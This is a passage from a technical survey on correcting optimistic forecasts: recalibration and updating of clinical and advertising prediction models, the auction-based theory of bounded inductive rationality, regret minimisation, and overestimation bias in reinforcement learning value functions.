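| 20 | 16 | 5 | 17 | 16 |
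| 40 | 36 | 25 | 29 | 33 |
| 60 | 30 | 45 | 41 | 33 |
| 80 | 58 | 65 | 53 | 58 |

The forecasts average 50 and the outcomes 35, so the mildest correction subtracts 15 from every forecast. This removes the average error but leaves the low forecasts too low and the high ones too high. Correcting the forecasts with Mincer and Zarnowitz's fitted line, which has an intercept of 5 and a slope of 0.6, removes the average error and also pulls the forecasts closer together.

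An isotonic map can take any shape as long as it never decreases. To fit one, the operator starts with the mean outcome at each forecast level. Wherever a higher forecast has a lower mean outcome, the operator merges the two levels and assigns both their average outcome. Here the forecasts of 40 and 60 both become 33.

For probabilities, the usual intercept and slope act on the log odds, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

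$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is called Platt scaling or logistic recalibration. With $b=1$ it multiplies all the odds by $e^a$, as a label shift requires.

Retraining, the strongest correction, re-estimates the whole model from the case descriptions. Unlike the other three corrections, it can raise the forecast for one case and lower it for another when both were originally 60.

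More flexible corrections need more data. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50, the mean error of 15 is three standard errors from zero, which is good evidence for a constant correction. The evidence for a slope correction is weaker, because the slope is only about 1.8 standard errors below 1. The remaining departures from the line are no larger than chance would produce, so the isotonic map may be fitting noise.

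Even a constant correction can make predictions worse. Subtracting a bias estimated from $n$ cases replaces the squared bias with an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. On average, this helps only if the bias is larger than $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is 5 points here.

### Which corrections can change the choice

Let $g$ be a correction that always gives a higher number for a higher forecast. If $\hat U(a)>\hat U(b)$, then $g(\hat U(a))>g(\hat U(b))$, so the option that ranked first still ranks first. Subtracting a constant and fitting a line with a positive slope are both corrections of this kind. An isotonic map cannot reverse the order of two options either, but it can make them tie, in which case the choice depends on how the system breaks ties.

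The argument holds only if every option gets the same correction. Suppose a system values a railway at 60 and a bus line at 55. If its railway forecasts have been 10 too high and its bus forecasts 2 too high, correcting each separately gives 50 and 53, so the bus line ranks first. Subtracting the average error, 6, from both would have left the railway first.

Applying the same correction to every option can still change whether to act at all, as an error shared by every option could in Willow's appraisal. Suppose each project in the table costs 40. The uncorrected forecasts would justify funding the projects forecast at 60, which are worth 30 on average. The constant correction lowers their forecast to 45 and the linear one to 41, so both would still justify funding them. The isotonic map lowers it below 40, so it would not.

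Applying the correction to probabilities can also change the ranking when the payoffs differ. An advertisement with a 10% chance of a click worth £1 has an expected value of 10p, and one with a 2.5% chance of a click worth £5 has an expected value of 12.5p. Subtracting one percentage point from both probabilities gives 9p and 7.5p, which reverses the order.

A correction learned from all options may not remove the optimism about the chosen ones. In *Calibration Matters*, Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) measured the remaining optimism using 15 million records from a public advertising dataset. For the 2% of test advertisements with the highest forecast click rates, the uncorrected forecasts implied 3.2% more clicks than occurred. Four standard corrections, including Platt scaling and isotonic regression, still left an excess of 1.6% to 2.3%.

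Fan and colleagues attribute most of the remainder to selection. They had also made the test advertisements differ from the training ones, to imitate a business whose records contain only past winners, and this difference may explain some of the remainder. Their method trains the model twice with different random seeds to measure how much its forecasts vary, then shrinks the forecasts towards their average, much as Smith and Winkler's remedy does. Used alone, it brought the error to −0.4%, with a standard error of about 0.5%, and left the ranking unchanged.

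### Testing the correction and restarting the monitor

The errors that set off an alarm tend to overstate the bias, because an alarm is more likely when chance has raised the mean error. Suppose forecasts are 0.05 too high, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and an operator runs the one-sided 5% test on 100 cases. The test raises an alarm when the mean error exceeds 0.082. In runs that raise an alarm, the mean error averages about 0.11, so subtracting it would leave the forecasts about 0.06 too low. When the forecasts are unbiased, the mean error in runs that raise a false alarm averages 0.10.

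The operator should estimate the correction from cases that arrive after the alarm, then test it on later cases by comparing their corrected and uncorrected forecasts. It helps to keep recording the uncorrected forecasts so that the next correction can start from them too.

If the correction passes, the operator resets the chart to zero, or the bettor's capital to 1, and feeds the monitor only forecasts made since the correction took effect. Outcomes of older forecasts may keep arriving for months, and including them could set off another alarm about a fault already corrected. Each restarted betting test also adds another chance of a false alarm. Allowing a 2.5% chance in the first run and halving that for each later run keeps the total below 5%.

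### Calendar, alarm or continuous updating

Some developers update their systems on fixed dates instead of waiting for an alarm. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, give the example of QRISK, a score for heart disease and stroke that its developers update every year. By contrast, the second version of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, came about 13 years after the first.

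Updating on a fixed schedule is easy to plan, but it may prompt a correction when nothing is wrong, and it lets errors build up between updates. Updating after an alarm avoids needless changes, but any correction has to wait for the alarm. A continuously updated model responds soonest, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that if it changes with every case, only one new case is available to test each version. Two patients with the same description may also get different forecasts on different days.

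Every schedule needs a data window, the stretch of past cases from which to learn the correction. A short window is noisy and a long one is out of date. If the bias grows by $d$ per case, the mean error over the last $n$ cases reflects the middle of the window, so it lags behind by about $dn/2$. The expected squared error of the correction is then about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\left(\frac{dn}{2}\right)^2,$$

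which is smallest at $n=(2\sigma^2/d^2)^{1/3}$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a bias that grows by 0.1 every 1,000 cases, the best window is about 370 cases, and the correction is typically off by about 0.03. A window of 100 cases gives a typical error of 0.05, and one of 2,000 gives 0.10.

### Evidence from hospitals

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) made an early comparison of these choices in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They used data on American patients who received lung transplants in 2007–2009 to build a model that predicted death within a year of the transplant, then applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010–2015. Mortality had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%, so the original model overestimated the risk of death.

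They compared five strategies, with updates every one, two, four or eight quarters. In a separate comparison, they updated every quarter but varied the window from one to eight quarters of data. The closed testing procedure in the table uses a series of statistical tests to decide whether to leave the model alone, recalibrate it or refit it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal.

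| Strategy, applied every quarter | Brier score, one-quarter window | Slope, one-quarter window | Brier score, eight-quarter window | Slope, eight-quarter window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.64 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.80 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.92 |
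| Refit the model | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

Each quarter had about 60 deaths, too few to estimate the model's 15 coefficients. When the model was refitted on one quarter's data, its forecasts were almost unrelated to the next quarter's outcomes. Even with eight quarters of data, refitting only matched recalibration on the Brier score.

Schnellinger and colleagues used the outcomes of each quarter's patients to forecast those of the next quarter's, although a hospital would have had to wait a year to learn them. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) allowed for such a delay in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which forecast whether hospital patients with COVID-19 would survive 28 days. They found that ignoring the delay makes updating a model look better than it is.

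The program checked the latest 2,000 patients with known outcomes, repeated the check every 500 patients, and updated the model whenever the average gap between forecast and observed survival exceeded 0.03. The test used 25,677 New York patients admitted between April 2020 and April 2022. Survival was 89% in this group but 77% in the earlier data, so a model that never changed was too pessimistic, with an average gap of 0.119. Updating only the intercept reduced the gap to 0.021, updating the slope as well reduced it to 0.016, and re-estimating the coefficients reduced it to 0.014. The model's ability to rank patients hardly changed.

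Levy and colleagues also tried a Bayesian version of one model that updated at every step. Its average gap was 0.024, compared with 0.015 for recalibrating the same type of model only after an alarm.

Later work supports recalibration when new outcomes are scarce. In the student surveys, Ma and colleagues compared updates based on 250 to 4,000 new answers. With 250, which would include only about 25 reported suicide attempts, correcting the intercept worked better than refitting in all 50 repetitions, and refitting made the ranking worse. Correcting the intercept met a preset calibration standard in 76–88% of repetitions with 1,000 answers and in 92–100% with 2,000.

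Full retraining can work well when data are plentiful. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, to simulate five years of forecasting daily demand for beds. The mean error was 2.6 beds with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 without retraining. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly and used a quarter of the computing.

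Alarm-based updating has also worked over longer periods. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes work by Sharon Davis and colleagues on kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, their monitor led to one retraining and two recalibrations, and the updated model was better calibrated than one retrained every year. But good calibration does not guarantee accurate forecasts. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of surgical outcomes from 2014 to 2023, which needed two, four and six recalibrations. Calibration stabilised in the models of death and pneumonia, but their accuracy did not recover.

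### When fresh data make forecasts worse

Online advertisers have far more data than hospitals and often recalibrate routinely. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested this practice on 40.4 million ad displays from ten days in October 2014; 17% of the displays led to a click. Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks on five days of data, used each to forecast clicks on the next four days, and then repeated the test with all dates one day later.

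For each test day, Liu fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the six hours before the forecasts. There were 48 applications, one for each combination of three models, four days, two starting dates and the two corrections. Liu measured the calibration error over 15 bins.

The best correction reduced the error by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038. But 16 of the 48 corrections increased the error, and repeating everything with two other random seeds gave 14 and 17 increases. In the worst case, the error more than doubled, from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

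A shortage of data is unlikely to be the main cause, since each six-hour window held at least 620,000 displays. In the worst case, the previous evening's forecasts were too low by 0.0071 on average, so recalibration raised the next day's forecasts. Those were already too high by 0.0031, so the correction made their optimistic bias worse.

Window length made a large difference. Liu compared lengths on the 36 applications whose test cases stayed the same for every length.

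| Window before the test day | Harmful corrections out of 36, across three seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15–18 |
| 3 hours | 16–20 |
| 6 hours | 13–17 |
| 12 hours | 3–5 |
| 24 hours | 9–11 |

A random sample from the 12-hour window, with only as many displays as the one-hour window, kept 88% of the improvement. Covering more hours mattered more than having more displays, as one would expect if displays in the same hour share their errors. Liu could not determine why 24 hours did worse than 12, because in this design the age of the data and the time of day change together.

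Liu also tried recalibrating only when the calibration error over the latest six hours exceeded a threshold chosen on the first set of dates. On the second set, this rule gave a mean error of 0.0082, compared with 0.0081 for always using isotonic regression and 0.0083 for never recalibrating. Always using Platt scaling gave 0.0075, but it had been the worse of the two corrections on the first set of dates, so an operator would have had no reason to choose it.

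In a simulated auction, recalibration changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. Small effects are normal when the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who slightly overvalues a display loses money only if the price falls between the true value and the bid. Both the chance of this and the average loss when it happens are proportional to the error, so halving the error cuts the expected loss to a quarter. Budgets that depend directly on the forecast number of clicks do not have this protection.

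The data come from one company over ten days, and the two sets of dates overlap heavily. They are enough to show that routine recalibration can do harm, but the advantage of 12 hours may not hold for other systems.

### How long to wait before retraining

After a sudden change, old cases may be useless for retraining, and new ones are scarce at first. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes CALIPER, a method for deciding when there are enough new cases. It is for streams of measurements in which similar situations tend to be followed by similar measurements. As each new measurement arrives, a simple regression predicts it from earlier ones recorded since the change. CALIPER repeats the prediction several times, each time giving more weight to the situations most like the present one. It starts retraining when there are enough close matches and the predictions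 consistently stay at least as good as those matches get more weight.

Experiments on motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems compared CALIPER with always waiting for 128, 512 or 2,048 measurements. No fixed number was best throughout. For one type of neural network, for example, 512 was the best of the three for the chemical plant and the worst for motion capture. CALIPER usually performed nearly as well as the best fixed number, without being given that number in advance.

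Retraining at these moments mostly beat adjusting the old model a little with each measurement. On the motion capture data, the same neural network had a mean squared error of 7.1 with CALIPER and 413 with continuous adjustment. But continuous adjustment did slightly better for a different network on the car data.

The method saves computation by avoiding trial retraining, but it also doesn't check whether the retrained model's forecasts are optimistic. It works better for sensors, whose next reading arrives immediately, than for investments whose value becomes known years later.

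### How a correction changes the next record

In the table of four forecast levels, the isotonic map lowers forecasts of 60 to 33, so a ministry with costs of 40 stops funding those projects. The map relies on only 25 outcomes with a mean of 30 and a standard error of 10. If the projects are worth 45, the ministry gives up a gain of 5 on each one and gets no new outcomes that would reveal the mistake. This is the hot stove effect that Denrell studies. A correction that leaves forecasts too high, by contrast, produces more disappointments and, eventually, another alarm.

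Applying the same correction to every forecast can leave a mistake that the record doesn't show. Suppose a system values railways at 60 and bus lines at 55, but has built only railways, which turned out to be worth 50. Subtracting 10 from every forecast makes the railway forecasts right, but it also lowers the bus forecasts to 45, although no bus lines have been built to test them. If bus lines are actually worth 53, the system keeps building railways, which are worth less, and its record looks perfectly calibrated. If the operator corrects only the railway forecasts, the system switches to buses, and the next record contains no railways. A smaller mean error in that record would partly reflect the switch from railways to buses.

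Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that follows up with patients whose forecast risk of readmission is high, which prevents some readmissions. Suppose a patient's risk is 40% without follow-up and 10% with it, and the hospital follows up with anyone whose forecast exceeds 20%. The first forecast is 40%, so the hospital follows up, and 10% of such patients are readmitted. A model retrained on those outcomes forecasts 10%, so the hospital stops following up and the rate returns to 40%.

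*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this kind of retraining. Under certain conditions, repeated updates converge on forecasts that correctly predict the risk remaining after the hospital has acted on them. These forecasts are suitable for planning beds, but to decide whom to follow up, the hospital needs to know the risk without follow-up, which may be much higher. It could estimate this by withholding follow-up from a small random group, but those patients would lose the benefit of follow-up for the sake of accurate forecasts.

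## Agents that must not overestimate: bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) makes freedom from optimism part of the definition of a rational agent. It constructs an agent that corrects itself as it chooses, whereas an alarm leaves an operator to correct the system from outside.

In this setting, the agent chooses one option from a finite list each round and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that this question has an answer. The agent tries to get the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

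The theory of bounded inductive rationality, unlike Bayesian decision theory, does not assume that agents can work out everything that follows from what they know. Suppose one option pays the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π and another pays 0.6 for certain. Following Bayesian decision theory would mean calculating the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. A sensible agent that can't predict the digit would take the 0.6.

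Another problem arises when the agent's own choice affects what the options are worth. In the "Simplified Adversarial Offer", a safe option is worth 0.5. A risky option is worth 1 if the agent's program, run on this same decision, takes the safe option, and 0 otherwise. The option a deterministic agent doesn't take is therefore always worth more, so no such agent can choose the best option, even one that knows everything, including its own choice. The same problem arises in games between players who predict each other.

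### A limit on one side only

In each round, the agent outputs a choice and an estimate of its reward. The estimate is the forecast utility $\hat U_t$ and the reward is the realised utility $u_t$. The cumulative overestimation after $T$ rounds is the sum of the forecast errors:

$$\mathcal L_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat U_t-u_t).$$

The agent does not overestimate if, for every margin above zero, the average $\mathcal L_T/T$ eventually stays below that margin. This condition is weaker than average calibration because it allows the forecasts to be too low by any amount.

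An agent can satisfy this rule by always forecasting 0, because no reward is lower. It can also satisfy the rule with inaccurate forecasts whose errors cancel out. For example, an agent that always takes a bet paying 1 or 0 with equal chance could alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1. Its errors would average −0.5 after forecasts of 0 and +0.5 after forecasts of 1, so the overall average would be zero. The rule also doesn't limit what the agent chooses, so the agent could keep taking this bet when another option pays 0.9.

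Any one-sided test has this weakness, including the alarms for optimism described earlier. If a ministry judged its forecasters only by how far projects fell short of their forecasts, the forecasters could pass by valuing every project at zero.

### Hypotheses that promise more

Oesterheld and colleagues compare the agent with a set of hypotheses to rule out this kind of underpromising. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The set might contain every program that runs within some time limit. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in any round where it promises more than the agent forecasts.

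The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. If $M$ is the set of test rounds and $h_t$ is the promise in round $t$, the hypothesis has the record

$$\ell_T=\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(u_t-h_t).$$

A negative record means that the rewards fell short of the promises.

The agent covers a hypothesis if the hypothesis outpromises the agent in only finitely many rounds, or if the record falls without limit over the rounds in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent. An agent that keeps rejecting higher promises therefore needs ever more evidence that they are false. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent "boundedly rational inductive" if it does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the set.

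An agent that always forecasts 0 does not satisfy this definition if some option reliably yields a reward of 0.5. The hypothesis that recommends this option and promises 0.5 outpromises the agent in every round, and its record never falls below zero.

### Betting on the digits of π

Oesterheld and colleagues show how the two requirements work together in a series of bets. In round $t$, the agent chooses between a known payment $x_t$ and a payment equal to the $2^t$th binary digit of π. The digits seem to be 0 and 1 equally often, and the agent cannot predict them better than chance. It should therefore choose the digit when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the known payment when $x_t$ is above 0.5.

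One hypothesis recommends the payment and promises exactly $x_t$. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's forecast is therefore at least $x_t$. Since the agent does not overestimate, its rewards must average at least as much as the payments. It could still meet this bound by taking the payment every time.

Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. When the agent tests it, the average reward is 0.5, so the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent must eventually forecast at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5, so in the limit the forecast is at least 0.5. The promise must be below 0.5 for this argument because the record of a hypothesis that promised exactly 0.5 would wander up and down, and the agent could reject the hypothesis whenever its record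 was very low.

The forecasts must therefore be at least the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5, and the rewards must match them on average. If $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, the forecasts average at least 0.65. Always taking the payment yields only 0.55 on average, and always taking the digit yields 0.5, so the agent can reach 0.65 only by taking the better option in nearly every round. Its forecasts also can't stay much above 0.5 and 0.8, because no choice yields enough reward to match them.

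The Simplified Adversarial Offer has a similar result. The hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent must average at least 0.5. The risky option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the safe option in nearly every round.

Promises also let the agent compare hypotheses that it tests in different rounds. Suppose each round offers several numbers, and the agent's reward is the number it picks. One hypothesis picks the highest number. A worse one picks the lowest number above 0.5, or the highest if none is above 0.5. If the agent tests the better hypothesis mainly when all the numbers are low, that hypothesis may have a lower average reward than the worse one. But if each hypothesis promises the number it will pick, both promises are accurate, and the better hypothesis promises more whenever their picks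 differ. Choosing the test rounds at random, as in a clinical trial, would also remove the bias, but it requires randomness independent of the decision problems.

### An auction instead of an alarm

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. It runs an auction among the hypotheses in imaginary money, and each round has four steps:

- Each hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole wealth if that is less.
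- The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the bid as its forecast.
- The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
- Every hypothesis receives an allowance.

The allowances must add up to an unlimited amount for each hypothesis over time, but the average total allowance per round must shrink to zero.

Suppose a new option yields a reward of 0.5 and a familiar one yields 0.6. One hypothesis recommends the new option and promises 0.9, and another recommends the familiar option and promises 0.6. Both start with a wealth of 1 and receive an allowance of $0.1/n$ after round $n$.

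| Round | Wealth of the overpromising hypothesis | Its bid | Wealth of the honest hypothesis | Its bid | Agent's forecast | Reward | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.100 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 1.150 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 1.183 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
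| 5 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 1.208 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.500 | 0.108 |

In round 1 the overpromising hypothesis pays 0.9, gets back 0.5 and receives an allowance of 0.1, which leaves it with 0.7. It still promises 0.9 in round 2 but can bid only 0.7, so the agent's forecast falls too. By round 3 the overpromising hypothesis can no longer outbid the honest one. Each broken promise reduces the wealth available for the next bid, so nobody has to detect the optimism or decide on a correction.

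The allowance slowly restores this wealth, so the overpromising hypothesis wins again in rounds 5, 13, 35 and 95, with later gaps growing by a factor of about 2.7. Each of these tests reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but they let it notice if the new option improves. If the option had started to yield 0.9 by round 13, the hypothesis would then have had enough wealth to bid its full promise and win round 14 as well.

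The auction also limits the agent's total overestimation. Whenever a forecast is too high, the winner loses exactly the forecast error, and no hypothesis can go into debt because none can bid more than it has. Therefore

$$\mathcal L_T=\text{money given out}-\text{money left}\;\le\;\text{money given out}.$$

By the end of round 5, the two hypotheses had received 2.457 in starting wealth and allowances and had 1.748 left. The difference, 0.708 after rounding, is the sum of the forecast errors.

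Oesterheld and colleagues suggest starting every hypothesis with no money and paying the $i$th hypothesis on the list $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the payments in round $n$ total at most about $1.645/n$. This limits the average overestimate to at most 0.085 after 100 rounds and 0.0016 after 10,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 and, unlike the statistical alarms, has no error rate.

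Coverage follows from the same accounts. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid and still loses, its wealth must be less than its promise, and so less than 1. But its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have lost nearly all of that allowance in tests, and its record therefore falls without limit.

The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses, but only slightly more, because it can add them to the auction gradually. If the agent had the same time limit, one of the hypotheses could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. This hypothesis would keep outpromising the agent, and the agent could never test it.

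### No deadline for correction

The definition constrains only the long run, so an agent could overestimate by 0.5 in each of its first million rounds and still satisfy it. The auction limits early overestimation, but it may take a long time to find good options. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld said that the speed depends on how soon the right hypothesis gets money and how much money goes to bad ones. A larger allowance gets money to the right hypothesis sooner but also funds more bad choices.

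Because the rule concerns an average over all rounds, past pessimism can offset new optimism. Suppose a hypothesis predicts 0.5 and its option yields 0.6 for 1,000 rounds, which builds a surplus of 100. If the option then yields only 0.1, the hypothesis loses 0.4 per round and can keep winning for about 250 rounds, even if a rival reliably yields 0.4. Each forecast in those rounds is 0.4 too high, but the agent's cumulative overestimation only returns to zero. Page's cumulative sum chart, whose total cannot fall below zero, would start to rise as soon as the rewards fell.

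The agent also has to keep testing hypotheses that have done badly, in case they were unlucky. Its mistakes therefore become rarer but do not stop. Oesterheld told Filan that the agent will still occasionally follow a hypothesis that is a complete disaster.

The theory also ignores later consequences. If a blue box gives a high reward now but lowers rewards for the next thousand rounds, the agent should still take it, according to the theory. Oesterheld suggested that hypotheses could promise the discounted sum of all future rewards instead. A hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan would then have to bid less, because another hypothesis might win a round halfway through and spoil the plan.

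Coverage doesn't rule out all pessimism either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their proof uses forecasts that stay too low. Suppose each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Both agents always forecast 0.5, and in 90% of rounds they both cooperate. They test hypotheses that predict more than 0.5 only in rounds when the other agent defects. Each test yields at most 0.25, so the records of those hypotheses fall without limit. The agents earn about 0.7 on average, so their forecasts stay about 0.2 too low forever.

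### Regret and randomisation

Most research on learning from repeated choices uses a different standard, regret minimisation. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by following the single rule that turned out best in hindsight, such as "always take the left box". A learner meets the standard if its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

Deterministic agents cannot avoid regret in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. If an agent takes the safe option in a fraction $q$ of rounds, it earns $0.5q$ on average. In hindsight, always taking the safe option would have paid 0.5, and always taking the risky one would have paid $q$, so the average regret is at least 0.25 for every $q$. An agent that tosses a fair coin can avoid regret if the environment cannot predict the toss, because both options are then worth 0.5 on average.

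Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in this way, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it. They also object that minimising regret can reduce the reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predicted choice, an agent takes option 1 with probability $p$. Option 1 pays $1/4+p/2$, and option 2 always pays $p/4$ more. Always taking option 1 earns 0.75 but leaves a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. Always taking option 2 leaves no regret but earns only 0.25.

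Researchers who study regret have made a similar criticism. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret is inadequate when the environment reacts to the learner. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) finds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation in that case. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which accounts for how the environment would have reacted to different choices. No learner can guarantee low policy regret if the environment can react to the whole past, but a learner can if it remembers only a limited number of rounds. Regret minimisation can therefore be repaired in some cases.

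An agent can sometimes gain by randomising. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes an agent that may pay $1 for one of two boxes, after a simulation of the agent has made the same choice. If the simulation took a box, the other box contains $3. If the agent and the simulation can randomise independently, picking a box at random gains 50 cents on average. If they can't, they always pick the same box, and the agent should buy nothing.

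Randomising also helps in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent that unpredictably takes the safe option with probability 0.75 earns 0.5625 on average, compared with 0.5 for always taking it. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory allows for this if "randomise with these odds" is one of the options, since they prove that their agents learn to earn at least the average value of an option with random payoffs. Regret minimisation doesn't lead to these odds, because always taking the risky option would then have earned an average of 0.75 in hindsight.

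*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends causal decision theory, which evaluates options by what they would cause. The paper considers a problem in which every tentative choice makes another option look better. It argues that in any realistic case, an agent that reasons causally would keep changing its mind, so its final choice would be effectively random. Forbidding randomisation would then amount to forbidding causal reasoning. The paper leaves open whether the same argument applies to the adversarial offer.

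Regret minimisation can also provide guarantees that hold after a finite time. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study a learner that chooses at random, with probabilities it calculates from its forecasts. They compare its reward with what the best option would guarantee in the worst case the model allows. This does not fully answer the Newcomb objection. If the models include one in which option 1 gives a reward of 0.75 and option 2 gives 1, an agent that always takes option 1 still has a regret of 0.25 per round.

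Appel and Kosoy need a separate limit on optimism because their models may specify only a minimum reward. If a model specifies a reward of at least 0.7 for an option and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model but too high. They therefore include a "pessimistic bettor" in the market that sets the forecasts. It bets as the auditor does in the betting test for optimism, so its wealth grows when forecasts are too high. The market sets forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant. The pessimistic bettor starts with about half of this wealth, so it can at most roughly double its money, which limits how far the forecasts can exceed the rewards.

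With a finite set of models, Appel and Kosoy's forecasts exceed the true expected rewards by a total of at most about $4.1\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, with 95% probability. After 10,000 rounds, the average excess is at most about 0.041. The auction's limit of 0.0016 is lower, partly because it compares forecasts with realised rewards and so doesn't have to allow for chance variation in those rewards. But the auction's limit doesn't cover how much reward the agent loses before it finds the good options. Appel and Kosoy do limit this loss, and their bound on total regret grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$ for two broad classes of problem. They note that their algorithm is not computationally efficient for one of these classes, which covers decisions made in several steps.

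## Optimism in learned value functions and world models

Unlike the agents in the theory of bounded inductive rationality, reinforcement learning agents usually have to consider later consequences, because an action that earns nothing now may lead to a reward fifty steps later. They therefore learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which forecasts the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Designers usually discount this total, so that a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the forecast utility, and the realised utility is the discounted total that the agent goes on to collect, called the return.

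### How overestimates spread to earlier states

An agent could wait until an episode ends and then compare its forecasts with the returns, but most agents update after every step. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent moves $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

This target adds one real reward to the highest of several noisy forecasts, and that highest forecast is too high on average, just as in a single choice. The update passes the excess on to the previous state, where taking another maximum adds to it.

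Suppose that every state offers three actions, all leading to the same next state, and that no action ever earns a reward. Every true value is then 0. Let each forecast equal its target plus a fresh, independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. At the last decision, the highest forecast averages 0.85. One decision earlier, all three actions inherit an excess of $0.85\gamma$, and taking the maximum adds another 0.85. At $k$ decisions from the end, the highest forecast averages

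$$0.85\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}).$$

With $\gamma=0.98$ this is about 7.7 for ten decisions, and it approaches 42 as the number of decisions grows.

When an agent acts on its forecasts, the results correct some of these overestimates, as in Denrell's account of learning from one's own choices. An agent that learns only from stored records does not get this correction.

### Double estimators

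In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, in which the agent learns two value functions from different experience. One picks the action and the other values it:

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_B\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_A(s',a')\big).$$

If the errors of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are independent, the lucky error that made an action look best in $Q_A$ has no effect on its value in $Q_B$. In the example, the target then averages 0 and no excess builds up. When the actions differ in value, the target averages slightly less than the value of the best action, because a worse action sometimes has the highest value in $Q_A$. For three actions worth −2, 0 and 2, the shortfall averages 0.16, the regret calculated earlier for that case.

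Independence is hard to maintain in large neural networks. Double DQN, a 2015 version for such networks, picks the action with the current network and values it with an older copy, which shares many of the current network's errors. Robots' actions are continuous, so there is no list of actions to take a maximum over. Designers instead train an "actor" network to produce actions that the value function, called the critic, rates highly, which has the same effect as taking the maximum.

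In 2018 Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger proposed training two critics and using the lower of their two values in the training target. If both critics are unbiased and have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower value is 0.56 too low on average. This underestimation counteracts the overestimation that arises from training the actor to choose actions with high estimated values, but the two effects do not necessarily cancel.

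### Predicted value minus return

The standard way to measure a critic's bias is to run the current policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), record $Q(s,a)$ at each step, and subtract the return that followed. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen et al., 2021) reports both the mean and the spread of these differences, because uneven errors can change the choice of action even when they average to zero.

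Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9. If a critic estimates their values as 9 and 10 respectively, its mean error is zero, but the agent picks the worse action.

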